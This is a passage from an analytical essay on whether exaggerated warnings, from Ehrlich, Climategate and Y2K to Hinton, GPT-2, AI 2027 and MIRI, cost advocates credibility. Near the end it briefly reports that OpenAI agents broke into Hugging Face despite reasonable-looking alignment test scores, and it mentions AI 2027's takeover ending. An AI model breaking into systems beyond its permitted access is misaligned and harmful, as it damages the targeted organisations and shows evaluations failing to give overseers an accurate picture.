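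No known survey measured how the failed prediction affected trust in Ehrlich or in environmentalists, but it did give their opponents something to quote. The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, quoted the book's opening lines to argue against a later paper in which Ehrlich warned that civilisation could collapse, partly because of climate change. Ehrlich also encouraged people to connect his record with that of other scientists. In 2023 he wrote, "If I'm always wrong so is science," on the grounds that other scientists had reviewed his work.

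Reason, a libertarian magazine, and The Daily Signal would probably have opposed controls on population and pollution even if Ehrlich had never written the book. The quotation may still have helped them persuade readers who had no firm opinion, but nobody has shown how many. Econlib (2014) wrote of Ehrlich that "few people have done so well by being so wrong," and he kept his audience for decades.

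The worst consequences may have come from people who believed the prediction. Air & Space's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation* links the book behind it to a wave of repression around the world. If that is right, campaigners who think only about their future credibility would miss the harm an overstated warning can do when people believe it.

### Climate scientists' emails and a wrong date

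In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, reported that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035. The glaciers were shrinking, but no sound evidence supported that date, and the IPCC withdrew it in January 2010.

Two months before the withdrawal, someone took climate scientists' emails from a University of East Anglia server and posted them online. Within a day, leading scientists faced accusations of fraud. Several investigations found no fraud or misconduct, according to a review abstract reproduced in *The legacy of climategate* (Curry, 2012).

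In *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (2013), Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues compared nationally representative surveys of Americans from 2008 and 2010. Belief in climate change, concern about its risks and trust in scientists had all fallen significantly. They concluded that the Climategate emails had reduced trust in scientists, mainly among conservatives and people with strongly individualistic views. Americans in general still trusted scientists more than any other source of information about global warming.

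This is the best measurement of lost trust in the four cases, but it is weak evidence about the effects of exaggeration. Leiserowitz and colleagues ran the later survey in December 2009 and January 2010, so most people probably answered before the mistake about the glaciers became widely known. The emails led to accusations of dishonesty, which may damage trust more than an honest mistake about a date would.

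Comparing two surveys also can't show what caused the fall. Leiserowitz and colleagues considered several other explanations, including the weak economy, a new president and Congress, less news coverage and an unusual winter. According to Big Think, Jon Krosnick, who studies public opinion at Stanford, thought it very unlikely that regard for climate scientists had dropped sharply, but he was relying on 30 years of experience and had no newer survey to check.

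The emails may have had more influence on television weather presenters, who can pass their doubts on to viewers. *Climategate Undermined Belief in Global Warming Among Many American TV Meteorologists* (Maibach, Witte and Wilson) found that presenters who had followed the story trusted climate scientists less than those who had not (an average of 2.8 versus 3.2). They also trusted the IPCC less (2.2 versus 2.7), even though the emails came from a single university. Distrust may therefore have spread from a few scientists to a whole institution. But presenters who already distrusted the IPCC may have been keener to follow the story.

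Presenters' politics helped predict whether the story had put them off, but their professional qualifications did not. Together with the survey of the public, this suggests that the emails mostly affected people already inclined to be sceptical, many of whom would probably have attacked climate policy anyway. Maibach and colleagues say only that the damage was "at least temporary". Neither study followed people long enough to show whether trust recovered, and neither measured any effect on climate policy.

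### The year-2000 problem

Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might have treated 2000 as 1900. People first worried about large business systems and then about lifts, cars, power stations and anything else with a chip. John Koskinen, who coordinated the US government's response, said afterwards that without the last two years of work "the world as we knew it would end".

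*The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) reports that governments and companies spent as much as $500 billion checking and repairing computer systems for the Y2K bug. When 1 January 2000 arrived, the most serious failure reported in Australia and New Zealand was a bus ticket machine that printed the wrong date.

Earlier warnings are hard to learn from because a successful precaution removes the evidence that it was needed. The table shows how this prevention problem works.

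| | Repairs made | No repairs made |
|---|---|---|
| The problem was serious | Few failures | Many failures |
| The problem was minor | Few failures | Few failures |

A country that made Y2K repairs would have had few failures whether or not the problem was serious, so its experience can't show whether the repairs were needed. IT World Canada concluded that there was no way to know whether people had spent too much. That conclusion is too strong, because some countries and businesses did very little to prepare, and what happened to them is evidence of how serious the problem was.

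Quiggin, an Australian economist, argues that most of the money spent preparing for the Y2K bug was wasted. He notes that Italy's official committee on the bug didn't meet until February 1999, and that much of Eastern Europe did almost nothing. The American and Australian governments began to withdraw embassy staff from some unprepared countries, but nothing serious happened there. Small businesses and schools that had made no repairs also had few problems. Quiggin thinks most organisations should have repaired only their most critical systems and fixed other faults as they appeared.

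He also thinks the evidence was available in time. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would happen during 1999, as computers began to handle dates in 2000. That implied nearly twice as many failures in 2000 itself. When no critical system failed in 1999, it was reasonable to expect few failures in 2000. But many organisations had made repairs by then, so 1999 was a fair test only for those that had not.

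Defenders of the repairs have several replies:

- Countries that did little depended less on computers. Quiggin accepts this for very poor countries but not for Italy.
- Unprepared countries benefited from repairs and information developed in the United States. Quiggin asks why Australia didn't save money in the same way.
- Many failures stayed hidden. More than 70% of American companies said in surveys before 2000 that they had already had a year-2000 fault, and the public hardly noticed. This shows that the faults were real, but also that companies could fix many of them as they came up.
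- The spending was like fire insurance, which isn't wasted if there is no fire. Guenier (2000), in *Y2K aftermath*, adds that the real danger was always faulty business records, and that the media invented the expert predictions of falling planes and melting reactors.

Some of the best evidence that the Y2K repairs were needed comes from the people who made them. A fault that someone finds and records is evidence of danger even if it never causes harm. In Computerworld's *Did IS Spend Too Much on Y2K Bug Fix?*, Frank Petersmark, a vice president at an American insurance company, said that the code his staff examined would have failed. In a comment on Quiggin's later essay *Y2K*, a software engineer recalled finding faults that would have affected a laboratory serving millions of patients in Queensland.

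These accounts don't justify checking every fax machine, and Quiggin agrees that critical systems needed work, so the two sides disagree mainly about less critical systems. Both had a stake in the answer, since Quiggin had predicted in 1999 that little would go wrong and the engineers had their own work to defend. No government carried out a serious evaluation, and 25 years later Quiggin thought hardly anyone had changed their mind.

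The people who issued the warnings seem to have suffered little for it. Computerworld reported that computer managers were mainly receiving praise, although some critics accused them of exaggerating. *Rankin On Thursday* (Rankin, 2000) reported that by 6 January 2000 some people were calling the whole problem a conspiracy by consultants. No known poll measured whether the public trusted computer experts less afterwards.

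One reason may be that managers could always say the repairs had worked. Quiggin points out that a manager who skipped the repairs risked blame and lawsuits if anything failed, while one who spent too much risked almost nothing. The date had also passed, leaving no continuing campaign for critics to attack. Climate and AI campaigns, by contrast, need support for decades.

The bill requiring 90 days of testing would face the prevention problem too. If it became law and no disaster followed, its supporters would credit the tests and its opponents would say the danger had never existed. There might be no equivalent of Italy to settle the argument, since a dangerous model released in one country could hurt people everywhere. But the laboratories could at least show that the tests had caught something by publishing the faults they found.

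### Forecasts that have expired

In *Apocalypse now?*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe, dating back to the first Earth Day in 1970, and recorded whether each one mentioned uncertainty and how large a presence it had online. By the end of 2020, 48 of the predicted dates had passed. All 48 predictions were wrong, and many gave their date with no sign of doubt, according to a university summary that Michie (2021) reposted in *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts*.

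The score of 48 failures out of 48 is partly a result of which outcomes people can observe. Rode and Fischbeck note that people can only observe an apocalyptic forecast when it fails. If a forecast of the end of civilisation had come true, nobody would be left to record it. The count therefore can't show that the other 31 predictions will fail, and it is better evidence of how certain the forecasters were than of how large the risk is.

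The study's more useful finding is that scientists mentioned uncertainty far more often than non-scientists did, but forecasts that mentioned it had a smaller presence online. In the experiments on numerical ranges, admitting uncertainty only slightly reduced trust in the speaker. It may reduce attention more, but the comparison of forecasts can't prove that, because cautious forecasters may also have been less famous or written for smaller audiences.

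Rode and Fischbeck recommend regularly making smaller, shorter-term predictions, so that people can see how accurate a forecaster is before judging a big claim. They did not ask whether the failed predictions had made anyone trust climate scientists less.

### The exaggerations nobody remembers

The four cases are well known because something clearly went wrong or failed to happen. People rarely tell cautionary tales about exaggerated warnings that worked or that everyone forgot.

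Exaggeration can look much more damaging than it is if historians write mostly about the campaigns it hurt. Suppose 100 campaigns exaggerate and 10 of them lose the public's trust as a result. If historians write about all 10 but only 5 of the other 90, two-thirds of the cases they cover will show damage, even though the true rate is 10%.

Luck also affects the record, because an overconfident warning that happens to come true looks like foresight. If the swine flu virus had spread in the autumn of 1976, Mathews's note might now be an example of good leadership.

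Exaggeration may also do damage that historians never see. A legislator who hears too many inflated claims might stop answering a campaign's calls, and neither side would write about it. Rode and Fischbeck's list avoids part of this problem because it includes little-noticed forecasts as well as famous ones. But to find out how often exaggeration harms a cause, someone would have to start with a list like theirs and measure what each audience believed before and after the predicted date.

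## Have strong claims cost AI-risk advocates credibility?

Strong claims have lost AI-risk advocates some credibility with specialists and given their opponents an easy example to cite. Nobody seems to have measured whether these claims have also reduced the public's trust. Only one of the five well-known claims in the table has clearly failed, and it was a forecast of what AI could do, not a warning of catastrophe.

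| Claim | Limits stated with it | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016: AI will soon outperform radiologists, so stop training them | Five years, or perhaps ten | Refuted for the profession, partly borne out for reading images |
| OpenAI, 2019: people could use GPT-2 to produce deceptive text at scale | Not sure that withholding it was right | Partly borne out |
| *AI 2027*, 2025: AI will far surpass people by the end of 2027 | One likely path, not a certainty | Behind schedule, main claim untested |
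| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 2025 | Only if someone builds superintelligence with methods like today's | Untested |
| Hinton, 2026: perhaps a year remains to set safeguards | "Maybe" | Untested |

### The radiologists who kept their jobs

At a conference in Toronto, Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*). Gans, an economist who was in the room, recalls that Hinton spoke with extraordinary confidence and that the other AI researchers on stage did not object.

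The advice was clearly wrong. The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% since then, but there are still too few. Their caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI tools made scans faster and cheaper. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites an official projection that employment in radiology will grow by 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

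Hinton was closer to the truth about reading images. By early 2026 US regulators had authorised about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, roughly three-quarters of them for radiology. Some read certain images at least as well as trained radiologists, according to El Espectador's *La IA no sustituirá a los radiólogos, pero cambiará drásticamente su trabajo*. A Spanish radiologist quoted in Xataka's *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos* says AI reads emergency chest and bone images as well as a radiologist or emergency doctor, but not as well as a specialist.

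The job survived because radiologists do much more than read images. They advise other doctors, monitor patients and perform procedures, so when software saves them time on one task, they spend it on the others. American public health insurance also pays for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading.

In 2025 Hinton said that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He did correct himself, but his account is generous to his original claim, because telling medical schools to stop training radiologists is a claim about the whole job.

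Some of the harm fell on people who believed him. A young doctor writing in The New Republic knew at least a few people who had chosen other careers because of such predictions. This is only an anecdote, but the profession has a shortage, so even a small effect would matter to patients.

Opponents of AI warnings now regularly cite Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists. In September 2026, *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong* (Bolt, 2026) used it to argue against what Bolt calls AI doomerism. Two months later, *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) contrasted it with a shortage of 600 imaging technicians in the San Francisco Bay Area. But those technicians mostly operate the scanners, and Hinton was talking about the doctors who interpret the results.

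Hinton expected AI to transform a profession faster than it did, so it's reasonable to be more sceptical of his dates. The error is much weaker evidence against his warnings of extinction, which depend on whether people could control an AI more capable than themselves. Audiences may not make this distinction, since participants in the experiments on confident witnesses held an unrelated error against the rest of the testimony.

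### GPT-2 and the charge of hype

In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI announced that it would release only a much smaller version of its language model GPT-2, because it worried that people might use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others or automate spam. It called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". People often remember OpenAI as having called GPT-2 too dangerous to release, which is a stronger claim than the announcement made.

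In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), the researcher Jeremy Howard described a largely negative reaction among academics who worked on language. They said that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to get media attention. The digital rights group EFF took no position on withholding the model, but criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up.

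According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, people who worked on AI policy were instead largely positive about the announcement, because they wanted researchers to start discussing how to publish risky work. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, an article in The Gradient defending OpenAI, made a similar argument. The announcement may therefore have lowered OpenAI's standing with engineers and raised it with policy specialists, though this rests on observers' impressions, not a survey.

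MIT Technology Review reports that OpenAI changed its approach in May 2019 and began releasing larger versions in stages. It published the full model in November, nine months after the first announcement. By then OpenAI had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but researchers working with the company had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism.

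The claim that people could misuse GPT-2 was correct, but any expectation of immediate large-scale harm was wrong. The lack of misuse is hard to interpret because OpenAI was withholding the full model for most of that time. But several researchers reproduced all or part of it, so determined people could have obtained something similar.

OpenAI was accused of hype even though it hedged its claims. A company that withholds a product because of its power also advertises that power, however carefully it words the announcement. Outsiders who can't examine the product have to rely on the company's account of it.

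### Two titles that say more than their authors

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, and four co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In its month-by-month scenario, AI takes over programming at a leading company early in 2027 and far surpasses people by the end of that year. In one of its two endings, AI kills almost everyone around 2030. The authors presented 2027 as a likely year, but some of them thought later dates were more likely overall.

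In February 2026 the team graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They estimated that measurable progress had run at very roughly 65% of the scenario's pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on track. The end of 2027 is about 33 months after the scenario's publication. At 65% of the pace, the progress predicted for that period would take about 51 months, until around the start of July 2029. This is only an illustration, since the pace may not stay constant.

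Kokotajlo pushed his forecast dates back during 2025, to around 2030 for human-level AI, and brought them forward again in the spring of 2026. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) told a subcommittee that he guessed there was about a 50% chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028. Automating AI research is a different milestone from human-level AI, so the 2028 and 2030 dates are not directly comparable.

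A forecaster who only postpones the date starts to look like he is protecting a belief. If he moves it in both directions and publishes grades for his past predictions, that is better evidence that he is responding to events. But many people will know only the forecast's title, and on 1 January 2028 they will probably remember the year in it and not the probabilities.

The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a conditional prediction without a date. In the book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares limit the prediction to superintelligence built with anything like current methods and understanding. No one has built such a system, so nothing has confirmed or refuted the prediction.

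The title nevertheless expresses much more certainty than most AI researchers have. The median respondent in the latest AI Impacts survey gave a 10% chance of extinction or something comparable, but that figure includes the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence. Suppose a respondent thinks there is an even chance that someone will build it, and that all the danger comes from superintelligence. Their 10% then implies a 20% chance of disaster if someone builds it, which is still far below the certainty of "everyone dies".

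Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly reply that a poll of researchers who haven't studied their argument proves little. They could also say that the argument itself is the evidence, but an argument about a kind of machine that doesn't exist yet can go wrong in many places, and their book's title doesn't allow for that possibility.

### "Maybe a year"

On 16 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a closed briefing on AI for members of Congress. Asked how long lawmakers had to act, Geoffrey Hinton said, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year," according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act*, citing NBC News. *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (Fourlis, 2026) reports that Hinton made the remark on his way out, so it was not formal testimony.

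Hinton was estimating how long people have to introduce safeguards. He did not say that a catastrophe would happen within a year. South Korea's SBS News omitted this distinction from its headline, *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실"*, which quotes him as saying that without safeguards people will probably lose control within a year.

The original remark is also very hard to test. If September 2027 passes with no new law and no disaster, Hinton could say that the chance to prevent a later disaster has been lost. Critics will probably count the remark as another failed prediction anyway. Hinton could have made the remark easier to judge by naming something he expected by then, such as a particular task that AI systems would do without help.

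Hinton's mistake about radiologists did not stop senators from wanting to hear him. Almost everyone who attended was a Democrat, but that may have more to do with Sanders hosting than with Hinton's record. The only Republican there, John Kennedy of Louisiana, said that even a 1% chance of AI endangering humanity deserved serious attention, although he didn't think Congress was ready to attempt a global solution.

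### The case against the warnings

Critics can make a strong case that warnings about AI ending the world are fearmongering. Nobody can check such a prediction in time to hold the people who made it responsible. Those people may gain donations, investment or laws that suit them, while people whom AI is already harming get less attention. Some of the claims by advocates that can be checked, such as Hinton's about radiologists, have been far too confident.

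*Nature*'s editors made part of this case in a June 2023 editorial, which Price quotes. They called warnings of existential risk "fearmongering narratives" and contrasted them with serious discussion of actual risks. They also suggested that talk of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening arguments for regulating them.

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was scaring people into accepting rules that would suit it. He blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he thought were hurting start-ups.

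*Nature*'s editors thought fear was helping companies avoid regulation, while Sacks thought it was leading to too much regulation. Both could be partly right if fear leads to rules that only large companies can afford to follow and delays rules on bias or surveillance. But California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, is a poor example of a company using fear to burden smaller competitors, since its main requirements fall on large developers like Anthropic.

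Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised exaggerated claims about AI, objected that the reaction to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was overblown. Anthropic had limited access to the model because it could find and exploit flaws in software. Marcus favours regulating AI and saw the model as one more reason to prepare, but not as the immediate threat that people had been led to fear.

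Marcus's complaint resembles the one about GPT-2, and some of the same people were involved. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who helped write OpenAI's 2019 announcement, later co-founded Anthropic. Three months after Marcus's criticism, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in shows that it was reasonable to worry about AI and hacking, but not whether Anthropic had described its own model accurately.

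A speaker's motive doesn't settle whether a warning is true, because a company can profit from a real danger. Not everyone who gives warnings has a company's motive, either. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, and Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI partly for the same reason. Kokotajlo now runs a nonprofit, which has its own financial interest in donors being worried.

Kokotajlo also proposes a way to tell a sincere call for restraint from regulatory capture. He says that if the government really makes companies slow down, Anthropic's and OpenAI's progress towards automating AI research should visibly slow. This would show that the companies had given something up, but it would not quite rule out self-interest, because a company in the lead might welcome a slowdown that also bound its rivals.

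### Why a small chance can be enough

Price thinks *Nature*'s editors set the wrong standard of proof. He argues that the worse a possible loss is, the less likely it has to be to justify a warning, and that this applies most of all to extinction.

Price draws on the philosopher Heather Douglas, who compares hospitals with courts. Emergency doctors investigate many patients who turn out to be healthy, because missing a heart attack is so harmful. Criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. In both cases, the side whose mistake would do more damage has to meet the higher standard of proof. Price argues that for AI, this standard applies to people who want to dismiss the danger.

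He uses the accident rate in commercial aviation as a crude upper limit on the risk that might be acceptable from a technology that could kill everyone. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, that rate is about one per 10 million flights.

Even a confident sceptic's estimate of the risk would exceed Price's limit. Suppose someone is 99% sure that the warnings are baseless, but accepts the median researcher's estimate of 10% if the warnings are sound. Their overall estimate is then 1% of 10%, or 1 in 1,000, which is 10,000 times the limit.

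One objection is that engineers can estimate the risk of a rocket or an aeroplane from evidence, while estimates for AI are little more than guesses. Price replies that the difference is one of degree. Engineers had no large trials to rely on before *Challenger* either, and decision-makers have to use the best judgments they can get.

A more serious problem is that Price's argument supports attention to the danger but doesn't show how much people should give up to avoid it. A 90-day test takes some of a company's time. Stopping the most advanced AI research everywhere could delay medical treatments and much else, so only a larger or more certain danger would justify it. A critic can accept everything Price says about the burden of proof and still oppose stopping the research.

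If he is right, though, advocates have less reason to exaggerate. Someone who believes that a 1% chance of extinction justifies safety tests has no logical need to say that extinction is certain, and saying so gives critics an easier claim to attack.

Price also rejects the choice between present and future harms, because good regulation has to deal with both. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments support him to some extent, since they found little sign of distraction. Price concedes that resources are limited but thinks studying the two kinds of risk together would waste less of them.

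### Bluntness and caution

People who agree that AI could kill everyone still disagree about how to say so. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, wants governments to halt frontier AI development worldwide. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI says several people advised it to be more diplomatic and to avoid losing credibility by sounding strange.

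MIRI declined, saying that it was "simply telling the truth as we know it". It thought that plenty of other groups were already bargaining and building coalitions, and that many people at those groups agreed with MIRI in private but said something weaker in public. It also believed that audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them. Above all, it doubted that a moderate message could produce laws as strong as it wanted.

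MIRI accepted that some people might discount what it said or stop inviting it, but expected to keep its reputation for being straightforward. It gave no data to support that expectation and admitted that it was probably making some mistakes. A companion post, *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, calls honesty a good default and a way to get important ideas into mainstream political debate.

Some sympathetic readers were unconvinced. In the comments on *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* on the forum LessWrong, one complained that Yudkowsky had no good record of predicting AI progress, and called it a "cop-out" to say that the end point is easier to predict than the steps on the way. Another replied that scientists can predict the climate of 2100 without knowing the weather in two months.

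Climate forecasts show that it is possible in principle to predict a long-term outcome without predicting each step towards it. But climate scientists can test their models against more than a century of measurements, and nobody has comparable records of civilisations that built superintelligence. Outsiders therefore have to judge AI forecasters mostly by their predictions about the intermediate steps.

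Trippenbach and colleagues object to bluntness for a different reason. They suspect that the message "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" catches people's attention and then makes them defensive, because it reminds them of their own death. They think people already in AI safety misjudge the public because they are unusually able to face such a message.

They also point to internet searches. Few people searched for "AI extinction" even after the Center for AI Safety's statement and the 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. This suggests that concrete harms made more people curious about regulation. But we can't tell from searches whether those people trusted the people who had warned about extinction, and the surge may have had several causes.

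The two organisations also want different things. MIRI's main audience is policymakers and their advisers, and it thinks only those who fully accept the danger will pass strong enough laws. Trippenbach and colleagues want large numbers of ordinary people to demand regulation. A message that most voters reject could still persuade the few officials MIRI needs, and a message about children and chatbots could attract many petition signatures without bringing a worldwide halt any closer.

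Neither side has tested its claim about trust. Soares's talk at Harvard raised the audience's estimates of the risk, but the questionnaire results don't show whether people trusted him more or less. Trippenbach and colleagues tested which messages people found compelling, but how persuasive people find a speaker can differ from how honest they think the speaker is.

The dispute also confuses being blunt about how bad the outcome would be with being certain that it will happen. Someone can be blunt about the danger but tentative about its likelihood by saying, "I think there is a one-in-three chance that this kills everybody, and I would stop building it." The speaker hides nothing, and many years without a catastrophe would not discredit the claim. Someone who is 95% sure can't honestly say "one in three", so speaking bluntly means expressing that certainty and risking a greater loss of trust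 if the claim fails.

Advocates can also lose credibility by understating their fears. If a group tells legislators that it wants only modest tests while its staff privately expect extinction, a leaked message could make it look dishonest. The Climategate emails hurt climate scientists' credibility among conservatives even though investigators found no misconduct. A group can avoid this by stating its worst fear openly and explaining why it's asking only for modest measures.

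### Do extreme groups hurt the moderates?

An extreme group might make the whole cause look unreasonable, or it might make its moderate allies look sensible by comparison, which sociologists call a positive radical flank effect. The best experiments on this question are about protest rather than predictions.

In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff ran six experiments on movements that included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. Participants supported a movement less when its members blocked highways or vandalised property than when they protested in milder ways. In five of the six experiments, they also supported the movement's central cause less. They seem to have reacted this way because they saw the tactics as immoral and identified less with the protesters, largely regardless of their prior views on the issue.

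*Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and one about climate. People supported a moderate group more when the movement also contained a radical one. The same moderate group seemed less radical by comparison.

These results are compatible because a radical group can reduce support for itself, and perhaps for the cause, while its more moderate allies gain support. Whether the movement as a whole benefits depends on which effect is larger, and neither paper alone shows that.

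Simpson and colleagues varied the radical group's tactics separately from its demands, and found that the moderates gained from more radical tactics but not from a more radical agenda. MIRI's demand for a worldwide halt is extreme, but its methods are books, interviews and conversations, and it says it is not investing in protests. So there is no good reason to expect its message to make a 90-day testing bill look moderate.

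An extreme forecast may also affect allies differently from an extreme protest. A group that damages property makes allies who would never do so look better by comparison, but a confident prediction that fails may lead listeners to doubt everyone who relied on the same reasoning. MIRI has also said publicly that many people at more moderate organisations privately agree with it. A legislator who reads this has less reason to see those organisations as moderate, and might wonder what other views they keep private.

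No published experiment appears to have tested whether one group's exaggerated claim about AI changes people's trust in another group. The protest studies suggest only that people may judge groups within a movement separately.

### The same standard for promises

Hinton's forecast about radiologists was as much a promise as a warning, because he expected software to soon be better than doctors at finding disease. People who sell AI have made many such promises. At a Tesla event in April 2019, Elon Musk confidently predicted that the company would have more than a million self-driving taxis on the road the following year. It had none by the end of 2020, so his forecast failed more completely than Hinton's.

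Some statements both warn about AI and advertise it. Quiroz-Gutierrez recalls that Amodei warned AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Workers may hear this as a threat, but it may also suggest to investors how much labour Anthropic's products might replace. The prediction is untested because Amodei said only "could" and the five years have not passed. More recently, he has argued that AI may also transform and expand some kinds of work.

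Assurances of safety should be judged by the same standard. Kokotajlo told the Senate that the agents involved in the Hugging Face incident had apparently gone through some alignment training, which is meant to make AI behave as its developers intend, and had received reasonable-looking scores on alignment tests. If so, those scores gave false reassurance, even if OpenAI never exaggerated them. But a company that cited them as proof of safety would have overstated its evidence as much as a campaigner who says that extinction is certain.

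Critics who judge AI warnings by Hinton's worst forecast should therefore judge AI promises by Musk's forecast about taxis. Both judgments would be unfair, because one bad forecast doesn't show that every warning or promise about AI is false. It is more useful to compare dated forecasts with other dated forecasts, and a speaker's firm statements with that speaker's other firm statements.

### What surveys say about trust

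The public somewhat distrusts AI companies. In the Seismic Foundation's June 2025 poll in five countries, 42% of respondents thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did (Trippenbach et al.). This matters because company executives give many of the warnings about AI risk.

University researchers were among the trusted sources in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey. But neither that survey nor the five-country poll measured how much people trust campaigners like MIRI, or whether they distinguish scientists who warn about AI from those who don't. Advocates might share academics' good reputation, AI companies' poorer one, or neither.

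No known survey tracks trust in AI-risk advocates before and after one of their warnings proved wrong. The evidence that they have lost credibility consists of specialists' reactions to GPT-2, remarks by radiologists, and columns written mostly by people who already opposed the warnings. The evidence that they have kept it is no better. Senators still invite Hinton and Kokotajlo to speak, but politicians choose witnesses for many reasons, including fame and agreement with their own views.
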